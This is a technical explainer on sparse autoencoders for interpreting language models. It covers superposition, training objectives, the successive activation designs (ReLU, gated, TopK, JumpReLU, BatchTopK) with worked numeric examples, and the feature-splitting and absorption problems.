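# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models: how far their designs, training recipes and tests have converged

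## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would count as a settled recipe for one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active parts that people can try to name. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks produce their outputs by examining what happens inside them. The method became prominent in 2023, when a team at Anthropic and a separate group of researchers published versions of it within weeks of each other. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with autoencoders for much larger models, and several new designs appeared in 2024. Over the same period, researchers increasingly questioned whether the parts on the list match anything the model itself uses, and whether knowing them helps with any practical task.

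### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Inside a transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, every token has its own long list of numbers. Each layer reads that list, computes something from it and adds the result back:

x_(i+1) = x_i + (what layer i computed from x_i)

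This running list is the residual stream, an idea that the Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, credits to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A typical layer has an attention step, which carries information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The numbers at one of these places for one token make up an activation, a vector of n entries, which you can also picture as a point in n-dimensional space. Anyone running the model can read every activation exactly, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

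A neuron, a single entry of the vector inside an MLP, can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, even though it looks like the natural unit to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a small language model with 512 neurons and found one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Knowing which neurons are active reveals little if each has several unrelated meanings.

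The best-known explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a model represents features, meaning properties of its input, as directions in activation space. An activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues were not fully satisfied with any definition of a feature, but worked with the definition of a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store far more than n features if their directions can overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes every feature that overlaps with it look faintly active too.

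Their evidence came from very small networks. One had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The network could store the extra features because of its ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU removes negative interference without adding error as long as only one feature is active, and rare features are seldom active together.

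These results come from toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the same explanation for polysemantic neurons, with the same two conditions of sparse features and some tolerance for interference. But superposition in real language models is still a contested hypothesis.

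Superposition does not account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got neurons with mixed meanings. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features. Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build models with clean neurons and instead took apart an ordinary model after training.

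### The encoder, the decoder and their two aims

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a large stock, then finding the stock is a case of sparse dictionary learning, a problem that mathematicians and neuroscientists had studied for decades. An SAE is a cheap approximate way to solve it. It has two parts:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix W_enc, adds a bias b_enc and applies an activation function σ, which sets most of the results to zero. The output f(x) has M entries, with M much larger than n. Each entry is a latent, and its value measures how strongly it is active. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, then adds the results and a bias b_dec to get x̂, the reconstruction of x. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary.

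Training adjusts the weights to make two things small at once:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. S penalises activity among the latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The first SAEs used a ReLU for σ and an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, for S. Without some pressure towards sparsity, training would have a trivial solution, since an autoencoder with 2n latents can copy any activation perfectly by giving each entry one latent for its positive values and another for its negative ones. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and number of latents, fewer active latents usually means a worse reconstruction.

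Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger dictionary-learning algorithms but preferred the SAE for two reasons. It scales to billions of activations, and because it is about as powerful as one MLP layer, it is less likely to find structure that the model itself cannot access.

One latent in "Towards Monosemanticity" responds mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron that tracked the latent most closely fired on a mixture of non-English languages. "Towards Monosemanticity" leaves open whether a model is in some deep sense made of such features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. That is why many researchers now use "latent" for what the autoencoder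 learned and "feature" for what the model supposedly represents.

### Three features in a plane

A small example shows why sparsity matters. Three features lie in a plane (n = 2), and their directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues give this as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. The autoencoder has three latents, no biases and a ReLU for σ, and it uses the three directions as both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec.

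Suppose feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the others are off, so x = d₁. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets (1, −0.5, −0.5). ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns d₁, which is exactly x.

If features 1 and 2 are both active at 1, then x = d₁ + d₂. Latents 1 and 2 each receive 1 from their own feature and −0.5 from the other, so the outputs before ReLU are (0.5, 0.5, −1). After ReLU they are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns a vector with the right direction but half the right length. Better weights would not fix this, because no single ReLU layer can give the correct values for each feature alone and for every pair. If all three features are active, their directions cancel and x is zero, so no latent fires and the reconstruction is perfect even though the latents miss all three features.

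If each feature is active independently on a fraction p of tokens, a fraction p of the non-zero activations occur when both features are active. The autoencoder reconstructs 99 out of 100 non-zero activations exactly at p = 1%, but gets half of them wrong at p = 50%.

### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

L0, the average number of latents active per token, is a simple measure of sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give 20 to 200 as the typical range, because earlier work had found the most interpretable latents in that range.

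For fidelity, the direct measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over tokens. A perfect autoencoder scores 0, and one that always outputs the mean scores 1. In the triangle, the mean is zero and FVU is p/4. That gives 0.0025 when each feature is active on 1% of tokens and 0.125 when each is active on half.

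The other approach tests the reconstruction inside the model. Researchers run the model, replace x with x̂ at one place, let the remaining layers finish, and record how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the token that actually comes next. Some report the rise itself, H* − H_orig, where H* is the loss with the reconstruction spliced in and H_orig the normal loss. Others, Karvonen and colleagues among them, report the share of loss recovered:

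(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. The ratio can make an autoencoder look better than it is. If the normal loss is 2.0, the spliced loss is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12, the score is 98%, although a rise of 0.2 may mean the language model is considerably less capable.

An autoencoder's FVU does not fully determine its spliced-in loss, because later layers do not use every part of an activation equally. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the report on Google's open autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models, found that FVU was roughly the same at different places in the model, while the rise in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. Good scores on both sparsity and fidelity also do not guarantee that the latents are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could in theory rebuild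 every activation perfectly, using one active latent for each, and still provide no insight into the model.

### The choices that make up a recipe

Someone who sets out to train an SAE has to decide on all of the following.

- The activation function σ, which determines which latents count as active. ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU are the main candidates.
- The sparsity penalty S and its weight λ, together with any extra loss terms, for instance to revive dead latents, the ones that never fire.
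- The width M. Bricken and colleagues tried everything from 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons.
- The L0 to aim for.
- The initial weights. A common start sets W_enc to the transpose of W_dec, the arrangement in the triangle above, and lets training pull the two apart.
- The data, in both kind and quantity. Bricken and colleagues found that more of it made the results "sharper", by their own subjective judgement, and settled on 8 billion activations.
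- The place in the model: which layer, and whether to read the attention output, the MLP or the residual stream.
- The tests that decide whether the result is any good.

A recipe can be settled without fixing every number. Width and L0 depend on the model and on what the user wants, and McDougall and colleagues released each kind of autoencoder at several values of both. A better test is whether researchers still have to defend their choices to one another.

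### Exemplars, anomalies and four signs of convergence

Thomas Kuhn gave the standard account of how a field comes to that kind of agreement in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, an immature science has competing schools that argue at length over fundamentals. Consensus forms when one school solves a shared problem so impressively that others adopt its solution as a model, which Kuhn called an exemplar, or a paradigm in the narrow sense. Scientists draw new puzzles from the exemplar, along with ways to attack them and a standard for judging the answers. An anomaly is a result that resists explanation within the shared methods. Scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away where they can, and a crisis comes only when troublesome ones accumulate, such as findings that cast doubt on an instrument everybody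 uses. Kuhn's own cases, which include Ptolemy's astronomy and Lavoisier's chemistry, are far larger than a tool three years into its use. His vocabulary still fits, because the SAE is an instrument and most of the doubts concern what it measures.

Four signs would suggest that the field has converged. One is that independent groups make the same choices. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), both reasoned from superposition to sparse dictionary learning, and then to the same kind of network. But groups that agree may not be independent. Both efforts grew out of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, and the community is small. Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda, for example, co-wrote both *SAEBench* and *Gemma Scope 2*.

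Another sign is that teams reuse earlier choices in new releases without arguing for them again. McDougall and colleagues write that they "largely kept" the training method of Google's previous release. This is weak evidence, because a team has good reason to reuse its own code. Stronger evidence is that they also took unit-length decoder columns and a bias before the encoder from Anthropic's 2023 work, which they cited without arguing for either choice.

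If the field has converged, researchers should also be using common tests. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found no single metric that satisfied them, so they used several measures, including inspecting the latents by hand. Karvonen and colleagues later built a shared suite of eight measures and ran it on more than 200 autoencoders. Yet that same year, McDougall and colleagues saw no consensus on what makes a measure of quality reliable.

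Finally, researchers should agree on the aim and argue only about improvements. Kuhn expected a mature field to work on puzzles such as which σ gives the lowest error at a given L0. If researchers are still arguing over whether to decompose activations into sparse latents at all, the field either has no paradigm or is in crisis. McDougall and colleagues say that they are "less excited" about fundamental research into new SAE architectures, but this is hard to interpret, since it could mean that the design is good enough or that the interesting questions have moved elsewhere. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a lay overview of interpretability, is more pessimistic and says that researchers have given up hope of finding one true technique.

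## Why did ReLU give way to gated, TopK and JumpReLU activations?

In 2024, researchers proposed four replacements for the original pairing of a ReLU with an L1 penalty: gated SAEs in April, TopK in June, JumpReLU in July and BatchTopK in December. All four aimed for higher fidelity at the same L0.

### What was wrong with ReLU and L1

Bricken and colleagues subtracted the decoder bias from x before encoding it, so their version of the encoder and the loss was

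f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

L0 should be small, but it changes only in whole steps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The sum of the latents' values does have a slope, so it is used as a penalty instead. But halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder column at length 1. Another way is to multiply each latent's value by the length of its column inside the penalty.

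Shrinkage is harder to get rid of. Suppose that only one latent is active, that its direction is exactly right and has length 1, and that the feature's true strength is a. If the latent takes the value z, the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

The loss (a − z)² + λz has derivative −2(a − z) + λ with respect to z, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the autoencoder outputs 0.8 for a true value of 1. The loss is 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.36 at 0.8 and 0.40 at the correct value, so minimizing the loss gives the wrong value. One latent is active in either case, so the error doesn't make the activations any sparser. A feature weaker than λ/2 is set to zero.

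Statisticians knew this effect from the Lasso, a 1996 regression method with the same penalty, and Wright and Sharkey drew attention to it in SAEs early in 2024. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured it by finding the rescaling that would bring an autoencoder's reconstructions closest to the originals. On the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Google model, the reconstructions of a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 27.8 were 0.88 times the best scale. Those of a sparser one, with an L0 of 10.4, were 0.77 times the best scale, as expected with a larger λ.

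ReLU has another weakness that would remain even without the penalty, because a single number, the bias, controls both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented feature. When the feature is absent, interference from other features makes the encoder's output vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the output varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU that starts at 0 records the feature's strength correctly but also fires in half of the cases where the feature is absent. Starting at 1 cuts false alarms to about 16% of those cases, but the ReLU then measures strength from 1, so it needs a slope of 2 to get the average right. An encoder output of 1.5 then becomes 1, and 2.5 becomes 3. A better function would output 0 for anything below 1 and leave anything above it unchanged. The example is an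 intuition that they had not tested on a real model.

### Gated SAEs

A gated SAE uses one calculation to settle which latents are active and another to settle how active they are:

f(x) = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor, the gate, is 1 for each latent that meets the condition and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A second full encoder would add many parameters, so the two paths share their directions. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, so the second path adds only two parameters per latent.

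The loss has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

Here π is the gate's result before the comparison with zero. The gate is a step function with no slope, so the ordinary reconstruction term cannot train it. The L1 term can, because it acts on π directly, but on its own it would push every gate shut. The auxiliary term counters this by requiring the positive parts of π to give a good reconstruction too. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that these penalised, shrunken values do not affect the dictionary. Since the penalty is not applied to the magnitude path, it does not shrink the recorded strengths.

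Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ReLU autoencoders on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Training a gated autoencoder runs the decoder twice, which adds up to 50% to the compute for each step, so they gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents to compensate. On Gemma-7B's residual stream after layer 20, the ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 27.8 recovered 97.15% of the loss, and a gated one with an L0 of 28.5 recovered 98.58%. The language model's loss rose by 0.49 with the ReLU autoencoder and by about half as much, 0.24, with the gated one. Another gated autoencoder recovered 97.14% of the loss, about the same as the ReLU one, with an L0 of only 12.3.

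This is a big improvement, but after layer 6 of the same model, none of the nine ReLU runs had more than 39% of its latents alive, while most of the gated runs kept over 90%. Some of the gap at that layer may therefore come from failed training runs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also mention that pruning a ReLU autoencoder's many weak activations after training, which takes little compute, might have closed part of the gap.

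Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of the gated autoencoder's advantage over ReLU. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by freezing the encoder and decoder directions of a finished ReLU autoencoder and training only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the gated autoencoder, so the paper concluded that the gated loss also leads to better directions. A further experiment makes that conclusion look less secure. It discarded the encoders and used a slower search algorithm to choose the active latents from each dictionary. Gated dictionaries still did better, but the best gated one was only marginally better than the best ReLU one.

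Human raters found little difference in interpretability between gated and ReLU latents. They marked 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, which is compatible with no difference.

A gated encoder reduces to a simpler form because its two paths share their directions. If a latent's gate row is w and its magnitude row is ρw, with ρ positive, then the gate's condition w·x + b_gate > 0 is the same as ρw·x + b_mag > b_mag − ρb_gate. The left side is the magnitude path's output, and the right side is a constant, θ. A gated latent therefore returns the magnitude path's output when it exceeds θ and zero otherwise. This function is the JumpReLU, a name that dates from a 2019 paper on adversarial attacks.

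### TopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty altogether. Working at OpenAI, they took up a design that Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013, the k-sparse autoencoder:

f(x) = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. L0 is k by construction, so there is no need to train a series of autoencoders to find the λ that gives the desired sparsity. TopK also has no L1 penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that penalty causes. In practice, the loss needs a small extra term to prevent dead latents.

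Gao and colleagues checked this by taking the latents that the encoder activated and adjusting only their values to get the best possible reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders, the adjustment tended to raise the values, as expected if L1 had pushed them down. In TopK autoencoders, the adjustments were smaller and not consistently up or down. The adjustment improved the ReLU reconstructions but closed only part of the gap to TopK, which agrees with the result from the gated experiments.

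Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 latents, TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU, and about the same error as gated SAEs. ProLU is an activation with a learned threshold that Glen Taggart had proposed earlier that year. TopK's advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents. When they replaced GPT-2 small's activations with the reconstructions, TopK autoencoders with 131,072 latents had a better trade-off between sparsity and the model's loss than all the alternatives. They published these comparisons as curves and did not summarize the gain as a percentage.

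There was also some evidence that TopK latents are cleaner. Gao and colleagues automatically described each latent with short patterns of tokens, then checked how well the patterns predicted when the latent was active. At a similar L0, the patterns caught more than 1.5 times as large a share of the activations for TopK as for ReLU, with only slightly lower precision. Such patterns tend to miss faint, unexplained activations, so the result suggests that TopK removes many of them.

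TopK gives every token exactly k latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and wanted to constrain the average instead. They also found that training fits an autoencoder to its particular k. Allowing slightly more than k latents after training still lowered the error, but allowing many more raised it sharply. Adding a second reconstruction loss with 4k latents, at an eighth of the weight, fixed this but made the result at k slightly worse.

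### JumpReLU and the gradient of a step

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept a penalty but made it count the right thing. Their design gives each latent its own learned threshold θᵢ:

fᵢ(x) = πᵢ(x) if πᵢ(x) > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

Here πᵢ(x) is the encoder's output for latent i, and ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents on that token. Each active latent adds λ to the loss, however strong it is, so making it weaker doesn't reduce the penalty. In the earlier example of a single feature of strength a, using the latent adds λ to the loss and leaving it out adds a², so using it gives a lower loss when a is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.4 the threshold is about 0.63, so the autoencoder represents a true value of 1 as 1 and sets a value of 0.6 to 0.

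The thresholds are hard to train. If a latent's output on a token is 0.8, moving θ from 0.300 to 0.301 leaves the latent on with the same value, so the loss does not change and the gradient is zero. The same is true of almost every token and almost every θ, because the loss changes only at the isolated points where θ crosses an output.

The average loss over many tokens is not flat, though. When θ rises a little, a small fraction of tokens fall below it, and on those tokens the reconstruction gets worse while the penalty drops by λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues worked out the slope of this average exactly:

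slope = (E[Iᵢ | πᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ)

where Iᵢ = 2θᵢ dᵢ·(x − x̂) measures how much the latent helps the reconstruction on a token right at the threshold, dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is how densely the latent's outputs are packed around the threshold. If the latent helps by more than λ there, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold. If it helps by less, the threshold goes up.

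To estimate the slope from a batch, they used straight-through estimation, a trick that keeps the true function when computing the output but substitutes an invented slope when computing gradients. Their invented slopes for the two step-like functions are

for the JumpReLU: −(θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

for the count of active latents: −(1/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

Here z is the encoder's output, K is a kernel, which they set to 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere, and ε is the bandwidth, the width of the window around the threshold. With θ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, only tokens whose output lies between 0.0495 and 0.0505 affect the threshold, and each contributes (Iᵢ − λ)/ε to its gradient. Averaging over the batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the exact slope above. A window that is too narrow catches few tokens and gives noisy estimates, while one that is too wide counts tokens that are not really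 near the threshold. They settled on 0.001 for activations rescaled to a mean squared length of 1, and found that the kernel's shape hardly mattered.

The penalty trains only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights get their gradients from the reconstruction error alone, as in TopK. A variant of the penalty lets the user set a target L0 in advance.

The comparison used Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents and 8 billion training tokens per autoencoder, on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output after layers 9, 20 and 31. At equal L0, JumpReLU raised the model's loss less than gated SAEs did, and as much as TopK or slightly less. These results are again reported as curves rather than a single figure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the design a "mild improvement". It also took less computation to train, since it needs neither a second pass through the decoder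 nor a partial sort of the latents. Five raters who judged 405 latents found the three designs about equally interpretable.

JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did. These latents were fewer than 0.06% of the total, but they tend to be hard to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought that removing them might move JumpReLU's results back towards those of gated autoencoders. If so, part of JumpReLU's lead on fidelity comes from latents that users would rather not have.

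### BatchTopK

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) addresses the complaint about a fixed k by pooling the latents of all n tokens in a training batch and keeping the n × k largest values. Tokens still use k latents on average, but one can use many and another very few. The loss is the same as for TopK, including the extra term to reduce dead latents.

A token's result now depends on which other tokens are in the batch, which would be awkward when someone wants to study a single sentence. After training, one fixed threshold for all latents therefore replaces the batch rule, which makes the finished model a JumpReLU autoencoder. The threshold is estimated by averaging the smallest surviving value from each of many batches.

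Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8 and Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, with k set to 16, 32 and 64. It beat TopK on both models. The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The marker that opens every text, which carries little information, was among the tokens with very few active latents.

BatchTopK beat JumpReLU at every sparsity level on GPT-2 small, but the results on Gemma 2 2B were mixed. There, BatchTopK always had the lower reconstruction error, but it disturbed the language model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at k = 16. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure BatchTopK's interpretability but expected it to match TopK's because the designs are so similar. They considered the ability to fix L0 directly its main practical benefit over JumpReLU, although the JumpReLU variant with a target L0 already offered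 something close to that.

### The same numbers through every design

This example uses invented numbers for two tokens and four latents, with the encoder outputs in the first row of the table. The settings make every design except the plain ReLU average two active latents per token. For the ReLU trained with L1, every output is lower by λ/2 = 0.2, as in the derivation above, which assumes that the latents' directions do not overlap.

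| Design | Token A | Token B | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder outputs | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, −0.2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, −0.4 | – |
| ReLU, no penalty | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 3 |
| ReLU trained with L1, λ = 0.4 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Gated, gates opening above 0.6, 0.15, 0.25, 0.3 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 1.0, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2 |
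| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.6, 0.15, 0.25, 0.3 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2 |

The L1-trained ReLU and BatchTopK pick the same latents, but every value in the ReLU row is too small. TopK drops the 0.3 on token A and keeps the 0.2 on token B because it keeps the same number of latents on every token. The gated and JumpReLU rows are identical because the two designs compute the same function and differ only in how they learn the thresholds. Both discard an output of 0.5 from the first latent but keep 0.2 from the second. This makes sense if interference often produces outputs of that size in the first latent but not in the second. TopK and BatchTopK cannot set a separate threshold for each latent.

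### What the designs have in common, and how much the later ones gained

All four replacements cut off weak outputs and leave the surviving values unchanged. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes this in terms used in signal processing for decades. An L1 penalty leads to soft thresholding, which subtracts a constant from every value and sets anything that falls below zero to zero. A penalty on the number of active latents leads to hard thresholding, which JumpReLU and TopK perform. On this account, JumpReLU and TopK outperform ReLU because they correspond to the penalty that researchers originally wanted. In training, the designs also all apply the sparsity pressure to the choice of latents and use the reconstruction error to shape the values and the dictionary.

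The gains were very uneven. Replacing ReLU with a gated encoder roughly halved the number of latents needed for a given fidelity at many places in the models tested. TopK then reconstructed about as well as gated SAEs, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK, and BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on one model but had mixed results on another.

Even these small differences may not be reliable, because in every case the people who proposed a design also ran the comparison, and their own design came out level or ahead. TopK performed best overall in OpenAI's June tests but at best matched JumpReLU in Google DeepMind's July tests. The teams used different models, widths and amounts of training data, and a rival's design needs careful tuning to perform at its best. Bussmann and colleagues, for instance, trained JumpReLU with just three penalty weights per model, chosen to give an L0 close to that of their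 own autoencoders. There is little evidence for ranking the three thresholded designs from 2024, but several groups independently found that ReLU with L1 was worse.

### What later papers use by default

Later work largely treats ReLU with L1 as a baseline. *Llama Scope* (2024), an open set of autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, adopted TopK and cited its better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests only BatchTopK and JumpReLU because both are considered state of the art. It also converts its BatchTopK autoencoders to JumpReLU after training, as Bussmann and colleagues did. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used BatchTopK with a fixed threshold for every autoencoder it trained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used TopK by default and trained ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK versions for comparison.

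No single activation is the default for training. TopK and BatchTopK are common, probably because the user can choose L0 directly, and JumpReLU is the main alternative. The trained autoencoders differ less than the training methods, since gated, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders can all be run as one linear layer followed by a threshold.

Newer proposals keep the encoder, the decoder and the trade-off curve but change σ, which fits Kuhn's picture of puzzle-solving fairly well. AbsTopK ranks outputs by absolute value, so that one latent can represent a concept and its opposite. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) pursues a similar goal by extending the gated design. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) replaces σ with a trainable ratio of polynomials, cut off at zero, and proves that under two assumptions it has a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at the same expected sparsity,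 and than TopK when k is large enough. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) starts from the claim that TopK-based designs balance sparsity and reconstruction better than ReLU-based ones, among which it counts gated SAEs and JumpReLU. The 2024 comparisons don't fully support this claim, since JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B.

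## Do trained dictionaries settle on the right features, and what does Matryoshka training change?

Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders estimate a feature's strength more accurately than the original ReLU design, but they are still trained only to reconstruct activations accurately from few active latents. A dictionary can do this well with latents that don't correspond to anything in the model. Researchers have described four faults of this kind, and the better activation functions removed none of them.

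### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues noticed in 2023 that one latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. For example, their small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger one had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found another example in Gemma Scope, Google's open set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read one property from activations, to recognise the first letter of a token. In an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, two latents lined up with the probe for L. One fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l and the other on those that start with a capital L. To detect such cases automatically, they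 limited a probe to the k most useful latents, then allowed it one more, and counted the concept as split if the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by more than 0.03.

Chanin and colleagues don't think this splitting is necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and a user may want either the general concept or its two halves. Other splits are harder to defend. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes autoencoders that spread a single yes-or-no attribute over ten or more latents, each active on a small subset of examples with no clear meaning. The same thing happened in a toy model, and for any L1 penalty strength, it is possible to construct cases where it happens even with unlimited data.

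### Absorption: the case of "short"

In feature absorption, the dictionary keeps a general latent, but that latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction w, where s and w are perpendicular unit vectors. If we ignore everything else the model represents, the activation is s on most S-words and s + w on "short".

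The dictionary we want has one latent for s and one for w. Both fire at strength 1 on "short", the reconstruction is exact, and the L1 penalty is 2λ.

Another solution has a lower penalty. The S latent has the encoder row s − w, which produces 1 on other S-words but 0 on "short". The "short" latent has the encoder row √2w and the decoder column (s + w)/√2, so it fires at √2 on "short" and the decoder returns s + w. The reconstruction is still exact, but only one latent is active and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Reconstruction of other words is unaffected, since w never occurs without s. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short".

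Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on four synthetic features and saw this happen. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder learned all four perfectly. When feature 1 could fire only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not fire whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

They then found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a good "starts with S" detector, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts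 with S" direction.

To check that the model uses this contribution, they asked it for the word's first letter and set latents to zero. Zeroing latent 1085 hurt the correct answer far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the S component from the latent's direction before zeroing it. This is good evidence that latent 1085 had taken over the spelling information.

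Chanin and colleagues turned the test into an absorption rate. It is the number of tokens that show absorption divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. A correctly classified token shows absorption if none of the main latents for its letter fire, and one other latent dominates the model's answer and points partly along the probe's direction. Every language-model autoencoder they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of open ones. The rate was higher for wider dictionaries and for lower L0. It probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where the main latents fire weakly or several other latents absorb the feature together. It also covers only spelling, and only the layers up to 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because in later layers the model has already copied the letter information to another token.

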